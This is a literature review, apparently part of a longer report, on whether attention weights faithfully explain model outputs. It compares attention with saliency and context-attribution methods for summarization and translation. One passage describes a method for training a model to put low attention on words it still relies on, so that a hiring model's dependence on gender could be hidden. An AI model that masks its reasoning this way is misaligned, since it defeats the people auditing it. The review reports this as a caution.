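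The experiment shows that attention influences how often Llama-2 hallucinates, because the same model wrote different summaries when its attention changed, but it doesn't show that the original attention caused any particular error. Changing attention in many heads and across the whole source could lead the model to a safer sentence even if the mistake came from something else, such as what the model had learned about the topic. Repeating the experiment with random edits of the same strength, and choosing between drafts in the same way, would show how much the effect depends on where the attention goes.

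## Do attention weights explain a model's output?

Treating cumulative attention as a record of what a summarizer used assumes that source words with large weights strongly influenced the output. Researchers have disputed this assumption since 2019, at first mainly in experiments on small classifiers that read a text and choose a label. Such a classifier makes one decision from one set of attention weights, so an experimenter can change the weights and see whether the decision changes.

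### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions. The tasks were classifying texts, answering questions and judging how two sentences relate. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains predictions, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

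They compared attention with two such measures: the gradient, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to a word, and the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. To compare rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (word pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The table gives averages, shown as a range where results were reported separately for each class. The simple encoder in the last column processes each word on its own.

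| Data | Attention and gradients | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

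Noise in the rankings can't easily explain the low τ values. Long texts contain many unimportant words that are ranked nearly at random, which lowers τ, but the gradient and deletion rankings matched each other better than attention matched either, except on SNLI. The higher values for the simple encoder suggest that recurrence is a cause. A recurrent encoder mixes information between words, so the weight at one position also covers information from other positions.

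Next, Jain and Wallace changed the weights without changing anything else in the model. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and found many cases where the prediction barely changed, even though one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction almost the same, within 0.01 for classification. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was". With either set of weights, the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive.

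Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, suppose a classifier's score is a weighted average of three words' contributions, which are 2, 1 and 0. Weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give a score of 1, although their heat maps highlight no words in common.

The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes. Those predictions probably depended on a few words, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

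### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test that ignored any mixing in the encoder and examined only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's label changed. The classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

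Their main model attends to whole sentences in its last attention layer. Removing the sentence with the most attention usually affected the output more than removing a random one. In 8.7% of cases on one dataset, removing the most attended sentence changed the label but removing the random one didn't. The reverse happened in 1.3% of cases. But on all four datasets, removing the most attended sentence left the label unchanged in at least 85% of cases. This shows that a sentence can have a large weight without being necessary for the label. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the sentence, because several sentences can point to the same label.

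Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order until the label changed. A good ranking should require few removals. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it required more. In models that attended to individual words, both rankings often required removing a large part of the text before the label changed.

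The encoder again made a big difference. When it mixed only neighbouring words, the label changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent encoder, and with no encoder it changed after even fewer. Without an encoder, attention ranked words about as well as gradients or better.

### Attention as one explanation among several

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but rejected their argument from altered weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace overwrote the attention weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces each review to a single number, so it is unsurprising that a search finds other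 weights with the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrains the model. On two news datasets, this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so the model hardly needed attention there, and altering the weights could reveal little about whether they explain its output. On diabetes classification, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

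Another test is to train the same model from eight random starting points and see how much its attention weights vary by chance. For records without diabetes, the weights differed widely between these models, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less surprising. The weights could still be faithful despite this variation, because separately trained models may rely on different words.

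A third test gives the weights to a simpler model that looks at each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help. The last test trains a rival to the original model, rewarding it for making the same predictions with different attention:

loss = difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention

Here λ sets how strongly training favours different attention. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this produces one model that has to work on every text. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores with weights from several sources.

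| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped on all four datasets, while the rival's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. This is good evidence that ordinary training produces meaningful weights, but weaker evidence that those weights are faithful, because weights can highlight words that help a second model without showing what the first model relied on.

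The rival models also support part of Jain and Wallace's case. On IMDB, one matched the original model's F1 of about 0.90 with very different attention weights. Their average divergence from the original's was 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that researchers should therefore be cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. Whether attention gives a plausible explanation was, in their view, a separate question that requires asking people. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about what counts as an explanation.

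### Translation depends more on attention

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifying a single text is the wrong test case. In that task, the attention weights depend only on the text, so attention works like a fixed filter that gives some words more weight than others. In translation, the weights also depend on the decoder's state at each step.

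The table shows the effect of altering the weights. The figures are percentages correct for the first two tasks. For translation they are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Original | Weights shuffled after training | Equal weights in training and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | 85.6 | 89.9 |
| Comparing two sentences (SNLI) | 75.7 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
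| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 1.6 | 20.9 |

The collapse on SNLI follows from the model's design. The classifier receives only a weighted mix of the first sentence, and the second sentence affects only the weights. With equal weights, the model can't use the second sentence and has to guess among three labels. The result shows that attention carries essential information, but not that the most heavily weighted words are the most important.

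The translation result has a similar limit. Shuffling attention weights disrupts every step, and each wrong word can cause errors in later steps. A translation model trained with equal weights scored two-thirds as high as one with learned attention, so learned attention is important, but the model can partly do without it. In a Transformer translation model, shuffling cross-attention was among the most damaging changes because it left the decoder with almost no access to the source.

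Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, people judged them relevant in 84% of cases with the original weights and 12% after shuffling. The classifier was still right in 84% of the shuffled cases, so heavily weighted words that seem relevant don't show that the prediction needed those weights. On a question-answering task, shuffling reduced correct answers from 98% to 24%.

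### One word at a time

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) altered a recurrent translator's attention weights at one decoding step and checked whether it still produced the same word. They restored the original translation before testing the next step, which kept errors from accumulating. When the model translated the German "verfügbar" as "accessible", most of its attention was on "verfügbar". It still produced "accessible" when they removed that weight and put most of the attention on "alle" ("all").

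The test covered 139,465 output tokens. Of these, 68% were function words, such as "the" and "of", a category that here includes punctuation and the token that ends a translation. The table shows how often the model's choice stayed the same after each change.

| Change to the weights | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them, giving another word the largest weight | 33% | 6% |
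| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest weight | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
| Remove all attention | 9% | 0% |
| Keep only the largest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the largest weight and even out the rest | 86% | 86% |

Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention weights can't reliably justify a translation model's choices. They describe 68% and 21% as minimums, since other changes to the weights might preserve more words. But making the weights equal is a weak test of an explanation, because the most important word still receives some attention (11% in a nine-word sentence). Removing the largest weight is a stricter test, and it changed 85% of content words. Even so, positions next to the word that lost its weight may still hold information about it.

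The results for content words are fairly good evidence for attention as an explanation. Most content words changed when the largest weight was removed, and 83% stayed the same when it was the only weight left. So the most attended position often contained the information needed to produce the word. The content words that most often stayed the same when attention was altered include "bit", "thing" and "states", which may be easy to predict from the words before them. If summarizers behave similarly, attention should explain the choice of a new name better than the choice of "Trafford" after "Old".

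Attention was least informative about why the model stopped when it did. In 94% of cases, at least one change to the attention weights left the end token in place, and Moradi and colleagues advise against using attention to explain why a translation ended too early. Low attention to the end of the source may still help detect such translations (see the section on unsupported content), but it may be a result of stopping rather than the cause.

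### Why not use a method designed for the purpose?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked what people want from these explanations. In most of the papers, the goal was to find the input words most relevant to a prediction, and the intended user seemed to be a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods, including the gradient and deletion scores above, are designed for this. They usually account for the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe only one point in it, after the model may already have mixed information from different words.

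The usual practical arguments for attention are also weak. Attention weights are available as soon as the model has run, but computing a gradient takes only one extra pass and about one line of code. Anyone who judges attention by its agreement with gradients already has the gradients, so they have little reason to use attention instead.

Bastings and Filippova don't claim that saliency methods give complete explanations. Deleting a word can create a text unlike the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange. A list of word scores also can't show how words combine. For the false statement about Mayor Bell, "Bell" and "opposed" might both score highly, but the scores wouldn't show that the model connected the wrong person with the verb.

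Pruthi and colleagues developed a method that trains a model to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. Ordinary training doesn't reward this, but the method shows that a word with low attention can still influence the output. In a hiring system, for example, a developer could use the method to hide a model's dependence on words that reveal an applicant's gender.

Bastings and Filippova accept that attention may be useful for other users and goals. An editor checking a summary might benefit from highlights that lead to the right paragraph, even if they don't faithfully explain how the model wrote the summary.

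### What readers do with attention highlights

*Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) tested such highlights at the information company Thomson Reuters, on a tool that summarizes the allegations in court cases. The summarizer was a pointer-generator trained on 800,000 cases. The highlights showed its attention, averaged across steps and smoothed over five words, with darker blue for higher values. For comparison, another version highlighted passages whose wording overlapped with the summary.

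Two experienced editors reviewed the summaries. With attention highlights, their median time per case was 83 seconds, compared with 148 without highlights. The overlap highlights made almost no difference (118 seconds against 120).

Only two people took part, and the cases or growing familiarity with the task may have had a large effect on the results. Without highlights, one editor took a median of 132 seconds in the first round and 72 in the second, which took place three weeks later with different cases. The same editor took 73 seconds with attention highlights.

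Both editors agreed that they trusted the summaries when they had attention highlights. One saw only light blue and no mention of injuries, and felt confident that "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue". This inference, which attention-based omission checks also rely on, is risky. The system read only the first 4,800 tokens of each case and scored the rest zero, so it could not have highlighted an injury mentioned later.

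The highlights also helped in ways that don't require faithfulness. The editors sometimes added details from light blue passages to the summary. In one case, the summary wrongly described an insurance dispute as a car accident, and the highlighted text helped an editor correct it.

A larger follow-up, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned 206 law students to read three legal complaints with or without the same kind of highlights. All the students also saw a generated summary and answered questions about each complaint. Every second, software recorded which lines were on their screens.

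The highlights did not significantly change how students divided their time between parts of a document, and the time they spent on each part was not strongly correlated with the attention scores. In one of the three complaints, readers with highlights moved through the text more uniformly. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the editors' faster work probably didn't come from reading different passages. But the students' task differed from the editors', and answering set questions may have determined where the students looked.

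Despite its title, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) did not use attention weights in its experiment. Akula and Zhu showed people heat maps of the image regions that influenced a bird classifier. The maps came from five methods, including gradient-based ones and a propagation method that Bastings and Filippova list as an alternative to attention. The result therefore applies at least as much to saliency methods as to attention.

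The study does measure trust better than asking people whether they trust a system. Akula and Zhu divided 180 people into nine groups and asked them to predict when the classifier would be right and when wrong. People who saw heat maps did no better than those who saw no explanation. People did significantly better with two other kinds of explanation, one based on concepts such as stripes and one showing what change to the image would alter the answer. A similar test for summaries would measure whether attention highlights help readers trust supported sentences and doubt unsupported ones. Norkute and colleagues measured only the increase in trust that people reported, and that increase is harmful if it also applies to wrong summaries.

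### Where the dispute stands

Researchers have recently moved from asking whether attention is an explanation to testing particular uses of it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the debate and conclude that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the model. They warn that such tests can mislead. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant until researchers remove both.

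Researchers still argue that attention is one explanation among several. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses this argument to defend attention weights over the sentences of a legal case, and supports it by checking how predictions change when the most attended sentences are removed. Serrano and Smith's results show why that check is necessary.

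In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) agree that averaging attention across heads is unreliable for language models. They delete parts of the input, measure the effects on the output, and use these measurements to learn how much each head's attention should count. The resulting scores match those of methods that need many deletions for every new text, but take much less computation. Attention weights therefore contain information about the input's influence on the output, but the plain average used in most forms of cumulative attention can lose it.

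In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly changed attention in small language models. They added a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, in every head and layer. The strongest setting raised the average attention on these tokens by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens. The intervention had no measurable benefit in two models, may have harmed a third, and had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in a fourth.

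Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words and punctuation contribute through the information stored in their vectors, not through how much attention they receive. The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion for attention in general. The average attention weight rose only from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014. They confirmed this increase only at short distances, although they measured its effects at 40 to 90 tokens. They also raised attention on function words and punctuation, while a summarizer's errors usually concern names, actions and facts. Blocking unimportant source words in BART, described in the section on omissions, did change which content its summaries included.

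The finding is also relevant to uses of accumulated attention outside summarization. Dangal and Shakya point out that some systems save memory by keeping only the tokens that have received the most attention so far. Like cumulative attention diagnostics, this approach relies on the assumption that a high total means a token is important.

### Does summing make attention more reliable?

Some objections from the classification experiments apply less strongly to summarization. A summarizer's cross-attention changes with the text it has written, so it isn't the fixed filter that Vashishth and colleagues describe. A summarizer also chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so finding different weights that leave all those choices unchanged should be much harder than finding weights that preserve one yes-or-no answer.

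But summing attention weights creates a similar problem. Even if the weights perfectly explained each step, their total could fit several different accounts of how the model wrote the summary. For example, a decoder that scans through the source and one that attends to it evenly at every step can have the same totals.

The objection about mixed information applies fully to cumulative attention. Serrano and Smith found attention most informative when no encoder had mixed information between words, but a Transformer's encoder does this in every layer. If the encoder stores information about the Harwick library's closure at a full stop, every step that uses that information adds to the attention total for the full stop instead of "closure", and summing over more steps doesn't correct this.

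Summing reduces random variation but keeps systematic bias. We can think of the weight on source token i at step t as having three parts:

a(t, i) = relevant attention + constant bias for token i + random variation

Suppose the random part typically changes a weight by 0.05 and is independent at each step. Averaging over a 60-token summary divides this by the square root of 60, reducing it to about 0.006. But if a full stop always receives an extra 0.10, whatever the model is writing, its average stays 0.10 too high. Its total over the summary is then 6 units too high, a tenth of all the attention.

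Averaging can also hide attention that lasts only a few steps. Suppose "opposed" in the source gets 0.5 of the attention at two steps and no relevant attention at the other 58. At each of the two steps, this attention is ten times the random variation. Averaged over all 60 steps, it is only 0.017, less than three times the remaining variation. Averaging reduces the random variation by a factor of about 8 but the brief signal by a factor of 30. It therefore works best for patterns that last through most of the output, such as the fixed attention in fully detached translations, and worst for a single wrong word.

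Steps that hardly depend on attention also add to the total. If a 60-token summary had the same mix of words as Moradi and colleagues' translations, and its words were equally likely to stay the same when attention was altered, the model would still have chosen about 32 of the tokens under at least one very different set of weights. These tokens would supply more than half of the cumulative attention. An analyst could count only the steps that produce content words. This would remove many of the least informative weights but require a rule for deciding which words qualify.

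Comparing two outputs for the same source can remove a constant bias. If a full stop attracts an extra 0.10 of attention in both a correct and an incorrect sentence about Mayor Bell, subtracting one average from the other removes it. But if the incorrect sentence draws more attention to punctuation, as hallucinated translations often do, part of the bias would remain and could look like a change in which facts the model used.

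## How does attention compare with other ways of tracing a summary word to its source?

Raw attention weights are one of several ways to trace a summary word to its source. Researchers have proposed corrections to the weights, and other methods measure how the output changes when part of the source is missing. These methods also provide a standard for judging how much attention captures.

### What a weight leaves out

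A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose "council" has a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.1, while "closes" has a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 2. Their contributions have lengths of 0.07 and 0.6, so "closes" contributes almost nine times as much with less than half the attention. Summing attention over the summary doesn't remove this distortion, because the source's value vectors in an encoder-decoder model stay the same at every step.

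Another problem is that the encoder mixes information between words, as described earlier. Ter Hoeve, van der Wees and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* that there is no proof that the vector at a given position still represents the word at that position.

Finally, the cross-attention weights add up to 1 even when the summary so far is enough to predict the next word.

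### Correcting the weights

Norm-weighted attention replaces each weight with the length of the vector that the token contributes:

contribution(t, i) = a(t, i) · ‖v(i)‖

Here v(i) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it, and ‖v(i)‖ is its length. For a single cross-attention head, an analyst can compute cumulative attention and then multiply each token's total by ‖v(i)‖. The multiplication has to come before averaging over heads, because each head has its own value vectors. This correction lowers the score of a full stop that has a large attention weight but a tiny value vector.

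But a vector's length doesn't capture its direction. Two tokens that each contribute a vector of length 0.6 can cancel out if the vectors point in opposite directions, and the method would still give both a high score. The method also doesn't account for how the encoder mixes information between tokens.

Attention rollout deals with mixing by following the weights back through the layers. A position in a Transformer keeps its old vector and adds the information it receives from other positions. Rollout assumes that the two parts count equally, so it averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the old vector:

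R = ½(A + I)

Rollout then multiplies the matrices of successive layers. Suppose a decoder gives 0.8 of its attention to the full stop after "Anna Reyes opposed it" and 0.2 to "Reyes". The encoder has one layer, in which the full stop gives 0.9 of its attention to "Reyes" and 0.1 to itself, while "Reyes" attends only to itself. Rollout attributes 45% of the full stop's final vector to "Reyes" and 55% to the full stop. The score for "Reyes" is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56 and the full stop's is 0.44, which reverses their order in the decoder's raw weights.

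Rollout ignores the value vectors and the small networks between attention layers, it usually averages over heads, and its equal split is only an assumption. When it covers only the source, its scores add up to 1 at every step, so it can't show that a word didn't need the source. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) cites later work which found that combining attention this way can hide interactions between particular tokens.

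### Removing specialized heads

An average over heads is most informative when the heads matter about equally. To see what individual heads do, ter Hoeve and colleagues computed a separate cumulative attention for each head of a Transformer trained on CNN/DailyMail. The encoder and decoder had 32 heads each. Some decoder heads seemed to concentrate on places, people or organizations, but not in every article. One head that usually favoured names did not in a story about a craze for butter cookies in Hong Kong.

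In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, the same team (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) found that the most specialized heads gave about 30% of their attention to names, which made up 10% of the words. To test how much these heads matter, the researchers switched off one head at a time and compared the results on 1,000 summaries. Removing a head never changed ROUGE-1 significantly, except for the head that the model used for copying.

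They also retrained the model with a penalty that favoured shutting down heads. With 34 of the 64 heads removed, including 14 in the decoder's cross-attention, ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. The head that focused on places was among those removed, while all the heads that attended to neighbouring words remained.

These results show that an interpretable pattern can be unnecessary for good summaries. The original model may still have used the head, and another head may have supplied the same information after it was removed. ROUGE is also a coarse measure. If removing the location head changed "Harwick" to another town, the summary would lose only one matching word.

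Specialization also varies between training runs. A second model, identical except for its random starting point, had almost the same ROUGE-1 (38.81) but no location head, so a head that helps diagnose one model may have no counterpart in another. The two models' ROUGE scores on individual articles also differed by eight points on average.

Baan and colleagues hoped that sparser attention would be easier to interpret, so they replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. In the encoder, 97% of the weights became zero with almost no loss of ROUGE. When they used sparsemax in most of the decoder too, the heads became more specialized and nine of them mattered individually. But the model could then do without 43 of its 64 heads, including most of the specialized ones.

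### Does the word need the source at all?

Before asking which source words matter, Xu and Durrett (2021) ask whether any do. Their method in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* takes a summary by BART and predicts each token again under three conditions:

1. The summarizer sees the article and the summary so far.
2. The same summarizer sees only the summary so far.
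3. The original BART, before any training on summaries, sees only the summary so far.

They measure the distance of the second and third sets of probabilities from the first by summing the absolute differences over the whole vocabulary. This distance ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for completely different ones. A distance below 0.5 counts as agreement. In the two smallest groups below, the model that disagrees has a distance of at least 1.5.

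| Type of decision | Summarizer without the article | Original BART without the article | Share on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the summary so far | Agrees | Agrees | 17.6% |
| Dependent on the article | Disagrees | Disagrees | 69.6% |
| Learned from training summaries | Agrees | Disagrees | 2.1% |
| Learned in pretraining | Disagrees | Agrees | 2.5% |

About 8% of decisions fall between these groups. "Khan" after "Sadiq" is predictable without the article. The phrase "in our series of letters from African journalists" begins 0.5% of XSum's summaries, and the summarizer has memorized parts of it.

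The pretraining group is more surprising. After "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie", the original BART gives "Jenner" a probability of 0.99 without the article as input. The summarizer, also without the article, predicts "Min", presumably the start of "Minogue". Xu and Durrett suspected that BART's pretraining data included some of the test articles. They couldn't check that data, but they found 4.46% of CNN/DailyMail's test examples in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages of the kind used for pretraining.

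An analyst could use this step to improve cumulative attention by leaving out the decisions that don't need the source. But the test shows only that a model could have made the same prediction without the article. The model may still have used the article when it was present.

### Can the highlighted words restore the prediction?

For the decisions on XSum that do depend on the article, Xu and Durrett compared four ways of ranking source words:

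- Attention combines the heads of the last layer and leaves out special tokens.
- Occlusion hides one token or sentence at a time and measures how the predicted word's probability changes.
- Input gradient multiplies the gradient for each source token by the token's input vector.
- Integrated gradients computes gradients at several points between a fully masked article and the real one, and combines them.

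They then showed the model only the highest-ranked tokens and checked how well it could still predict the original word. In a second test, they masked those tokens and kept the rest. They repeated both tests with whole sentences, removing sentences instead of masking them.

The two tests can give different results. In one summary, showing only the word "minister" raises the probability of "Cameron" after "David" from 0.01 to 0.90. Masking "minister" in the full article leaves the probability at 0.99 because other words also point to Cameron, so "minister" is nearly sufficient but not necessary. The source word "Khan" has the opposite pattern for the first part of "Sadiq". Showing it alone leaves the probability at 0.01, but masking it lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.38, so "Khan" matters only together with other words.

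The table gives the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the original word. It is 4.61 without the article and 0.92 with all of it, or typical probabilities of 1% and 40%. If a ranking is good, the loss is low when the model sees only the top items and high when they are missing.

| Ranking | Show 4 tokens | Show 16 tokens | Show 1 sentence | Mask 4 tokens | Mask 16 tokens | Remove 1 sentence |
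|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.11 | 3.52 | 2.99 | 1.43 | 2.89 | 1.04 |
| Start of the article | 3.93 | 3.01 | 2.61 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| Occlusion | 3.36 | 2.23 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 2.98 | 1.86 |
| Attention | 3.15 | 2.33 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 3.33 | 1.59 |
| Input gradient | 3.03 | 2.19 | 1.86 | 1.97 | 3.27 | 1.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.85 | 2.08 | 1.68 | 2.15 | 3.46 | 1.74 |

Integrated gradients does best in every column except the last. Occlusion does best there, as we might expect, because it ranks sentences by the effect of removing each one. Attention does better than its reputation suggests, achieving 74% to 83% of integrated gradients' improvement over random selection.

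These conditions favour attention. Xu and Durrett had already removed the decisions that don't need the article, and they tested each step separately instead of summing attention across steps. They also showed or masked the neighbours of each selected token, counting them toward the total. BART often attends to the place in the article where the word it has just written appears, so the next word may be among those neighbours even if its own weight is small.

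No method restores the prediction with a few words. Even the 16 tokens chosen by integrated gradients give a typical probability of only 12%. This may be partly because isolated tokens are a strange input for a summarizer, although the rankings were similar in the tests with whole sentences.

Some predictions also depend on a combination of sentences. In 16.7% of cases on CNN/DailyMail and 6.0% on XSum, a pair of sentences raised the word's probability by at least 0.5 more than either did alone. In one of these cases, the summary wrongly says that Charlotte Dujardin will retire after the Rio Olympics, when the article says that her dressage horse, Valegro, will. A word in the summary became likely only when the input included both the sentence about their medals and the sentence about the horse's last Olympics. The summarizer seems to have combined the two sentences but replaced the horse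 with its rider.

### How much of saliency does attention recover?

Papi and colleagues made a similar comparison in models that transcribe or translate speech. These are encoder-decoder models, so their cross-attention works as it does in BART. To compute saliency scores, the researchers hid random parts of the recording 20,000 times and measured how much the probabilities of each output word changed. They then correlated these scores with the attention weights.

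For the English transcription model, single heads had correlations between −0.02 and 0.52. Averaging the heads in the last layer gave 0.59, and averaging all heads and layers gave 0.58. Across all the models, tasks and languages, this last average gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.63.

To find out how much of the mismatch arises because the encoder mixes information across positions, the researchers also hid parts of the encoder's output instead of parts of the recording. The correlations between attention and saliency rose to between 0.52 and 0.75. Mixing therefore explains part of the mismatch, but attention still differs from saliency even when both are measured on the encoder's output, where the decoder applies attention.

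The paper describes these correlations as percentages, which is why its title calls cross-attention "half explanation". But the share of variation explained is usually measured by squaring the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 doesn't mean that attention captures half of the relevant information. By this measure, attention accounts for 24% to 40% of the variation in saliency for the recording and 27% to 57% for the encoder's output. Saliency is also an estimate, so even a perfect measure of influence might not correlate perfectly with it.

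A deletion test evaluates each set of scores separately. Papi and colleagues removed the parts of the recording that each set ranked highest and measured how quickly the transcription got worse. Attention scored 41.2, compared with 52.9 for saliency scores reduced to the same time resolution. The full saliency scores, which also distinguish sound frequencies, reached 91.3. Most of the difference between 41.2 and 91.3 therefore comes from detail that attention over time can't represent.

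The numbers may not apply to summarization. Attention is probably harder to interpret there, because a summary word can depend on several distant passages, whereas a transcript follows its recording in order.

### Attributing a statement to its context

For large language models, researchers call this problem context attribution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to write it. For example, no sentence in the Harwick article supports the claim that Mayor Bell opposed the closure, but the model may have written that claim because of the sentence saying that Bell supported the plan and Reyes opposed it.

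ContextCite looks for causes as follows:

1. It makes random versions of the source, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each version, it computes the probability that the model would write the same statement.
3. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are easier to model as a sum.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

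If leaving out the sentence about Bell and Reyes usually lowers the probability of the false claim from 0.9 to 0.2, the log-odds fall from 2.2 to −1.4 and the sentence scores about 3.6. The fitting method favours setting most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This reduces the number of versions of the source needed. In one example, 32 were enough for a source of 98 sentences.

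The method described in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, called AT2, uses the same kind of deletions to train a score based on attention. For a source sentence s, the score is

score(s) = θ₁ · A₁(s) + θ₂ · A₂(s) + … over all heads

where A₁(s) is the step-averaged attention that the first head gives to the sentence's tokens, and θ₁ is that head's learned coefficient. With equal coefficients, this is the ordinary average over heads. AT2 is therefore a form of cumulative attention that learns which heads to count.

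Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries from CNN/DailyMail and three question-answering datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much the probability of the statement fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 beat plain average attention and gradients, and roughly matched ContextCite when ContextCite used many deletions. Plain average attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini.

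In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football game and listed a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. AT2 gave high scores to words related to those field goals, while average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

AT2 learns its coefficients separately for each model. The large coefficients are mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama, so an analyst can't just pick the same layers in every model. AT2 also adds up the effects of separate source tokens, so it misses combinations like the one in the dressage summary. Attention can also favour words relevant to a candidate output that the model didn't generate.

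The approach may not work on every architecture either. *Jevidence* (2026) tested AT2 on models that choose between given options. On four models with the Gemma architecture, AT2's first choice was correct only 28% to 43% of the time. These models don't write a response, so AT2 could use attention from only one position, with no steps to average over.

### When the model already knows the fact

Deletion can also miss the passage that supports a summary. If the model learned the same fact in training, it may write that fact with or without the source. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that the supporting passage then gets a score near zero.

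Researchers compared four attribution methods, including ContextCite, on models before and after further training taught them some of the facts in the sources. If the scores depended only on the passages, the rankings should have stayed the same. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure of the methods, because a passage that supports an answer should get credit for it. That is reasonable if the goal is to help a reader check the answer. If the goal is to explain the output, the change may be correct, since a model that has learned a fact may depend less on the passage. A low score shows that the model didn't need the passage, but not whether it read the fact there, remembered it, or did both.

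A high attention weight on a source passage would suggest that the model took in information from the passage, but not that this information affected its choice of summary word.

### Finding the passage without looking inside the model

A reader who only wants to check a summary may not need to know what the model used. In *Where Did That Come From?*, Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) match each summary sentence to the source sentences most useful for judging it, even if the summary is wrong. The best match for the false claim about Bell would be the sentence that contradicts it, and the best match for the "90-year-old library" would be the sentence where a reader would expect to find the building's age.

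Ten trained annotators matched 300 summaries of interviews and meetings to their sources. Two experts then sorted a sample of the unsupported sentences. The source contradicted 11% of them and contained similar but different information for 36%. For another 36%, the source had a place where the information should have been but wasn't, and for 17% it had no relevant passage.

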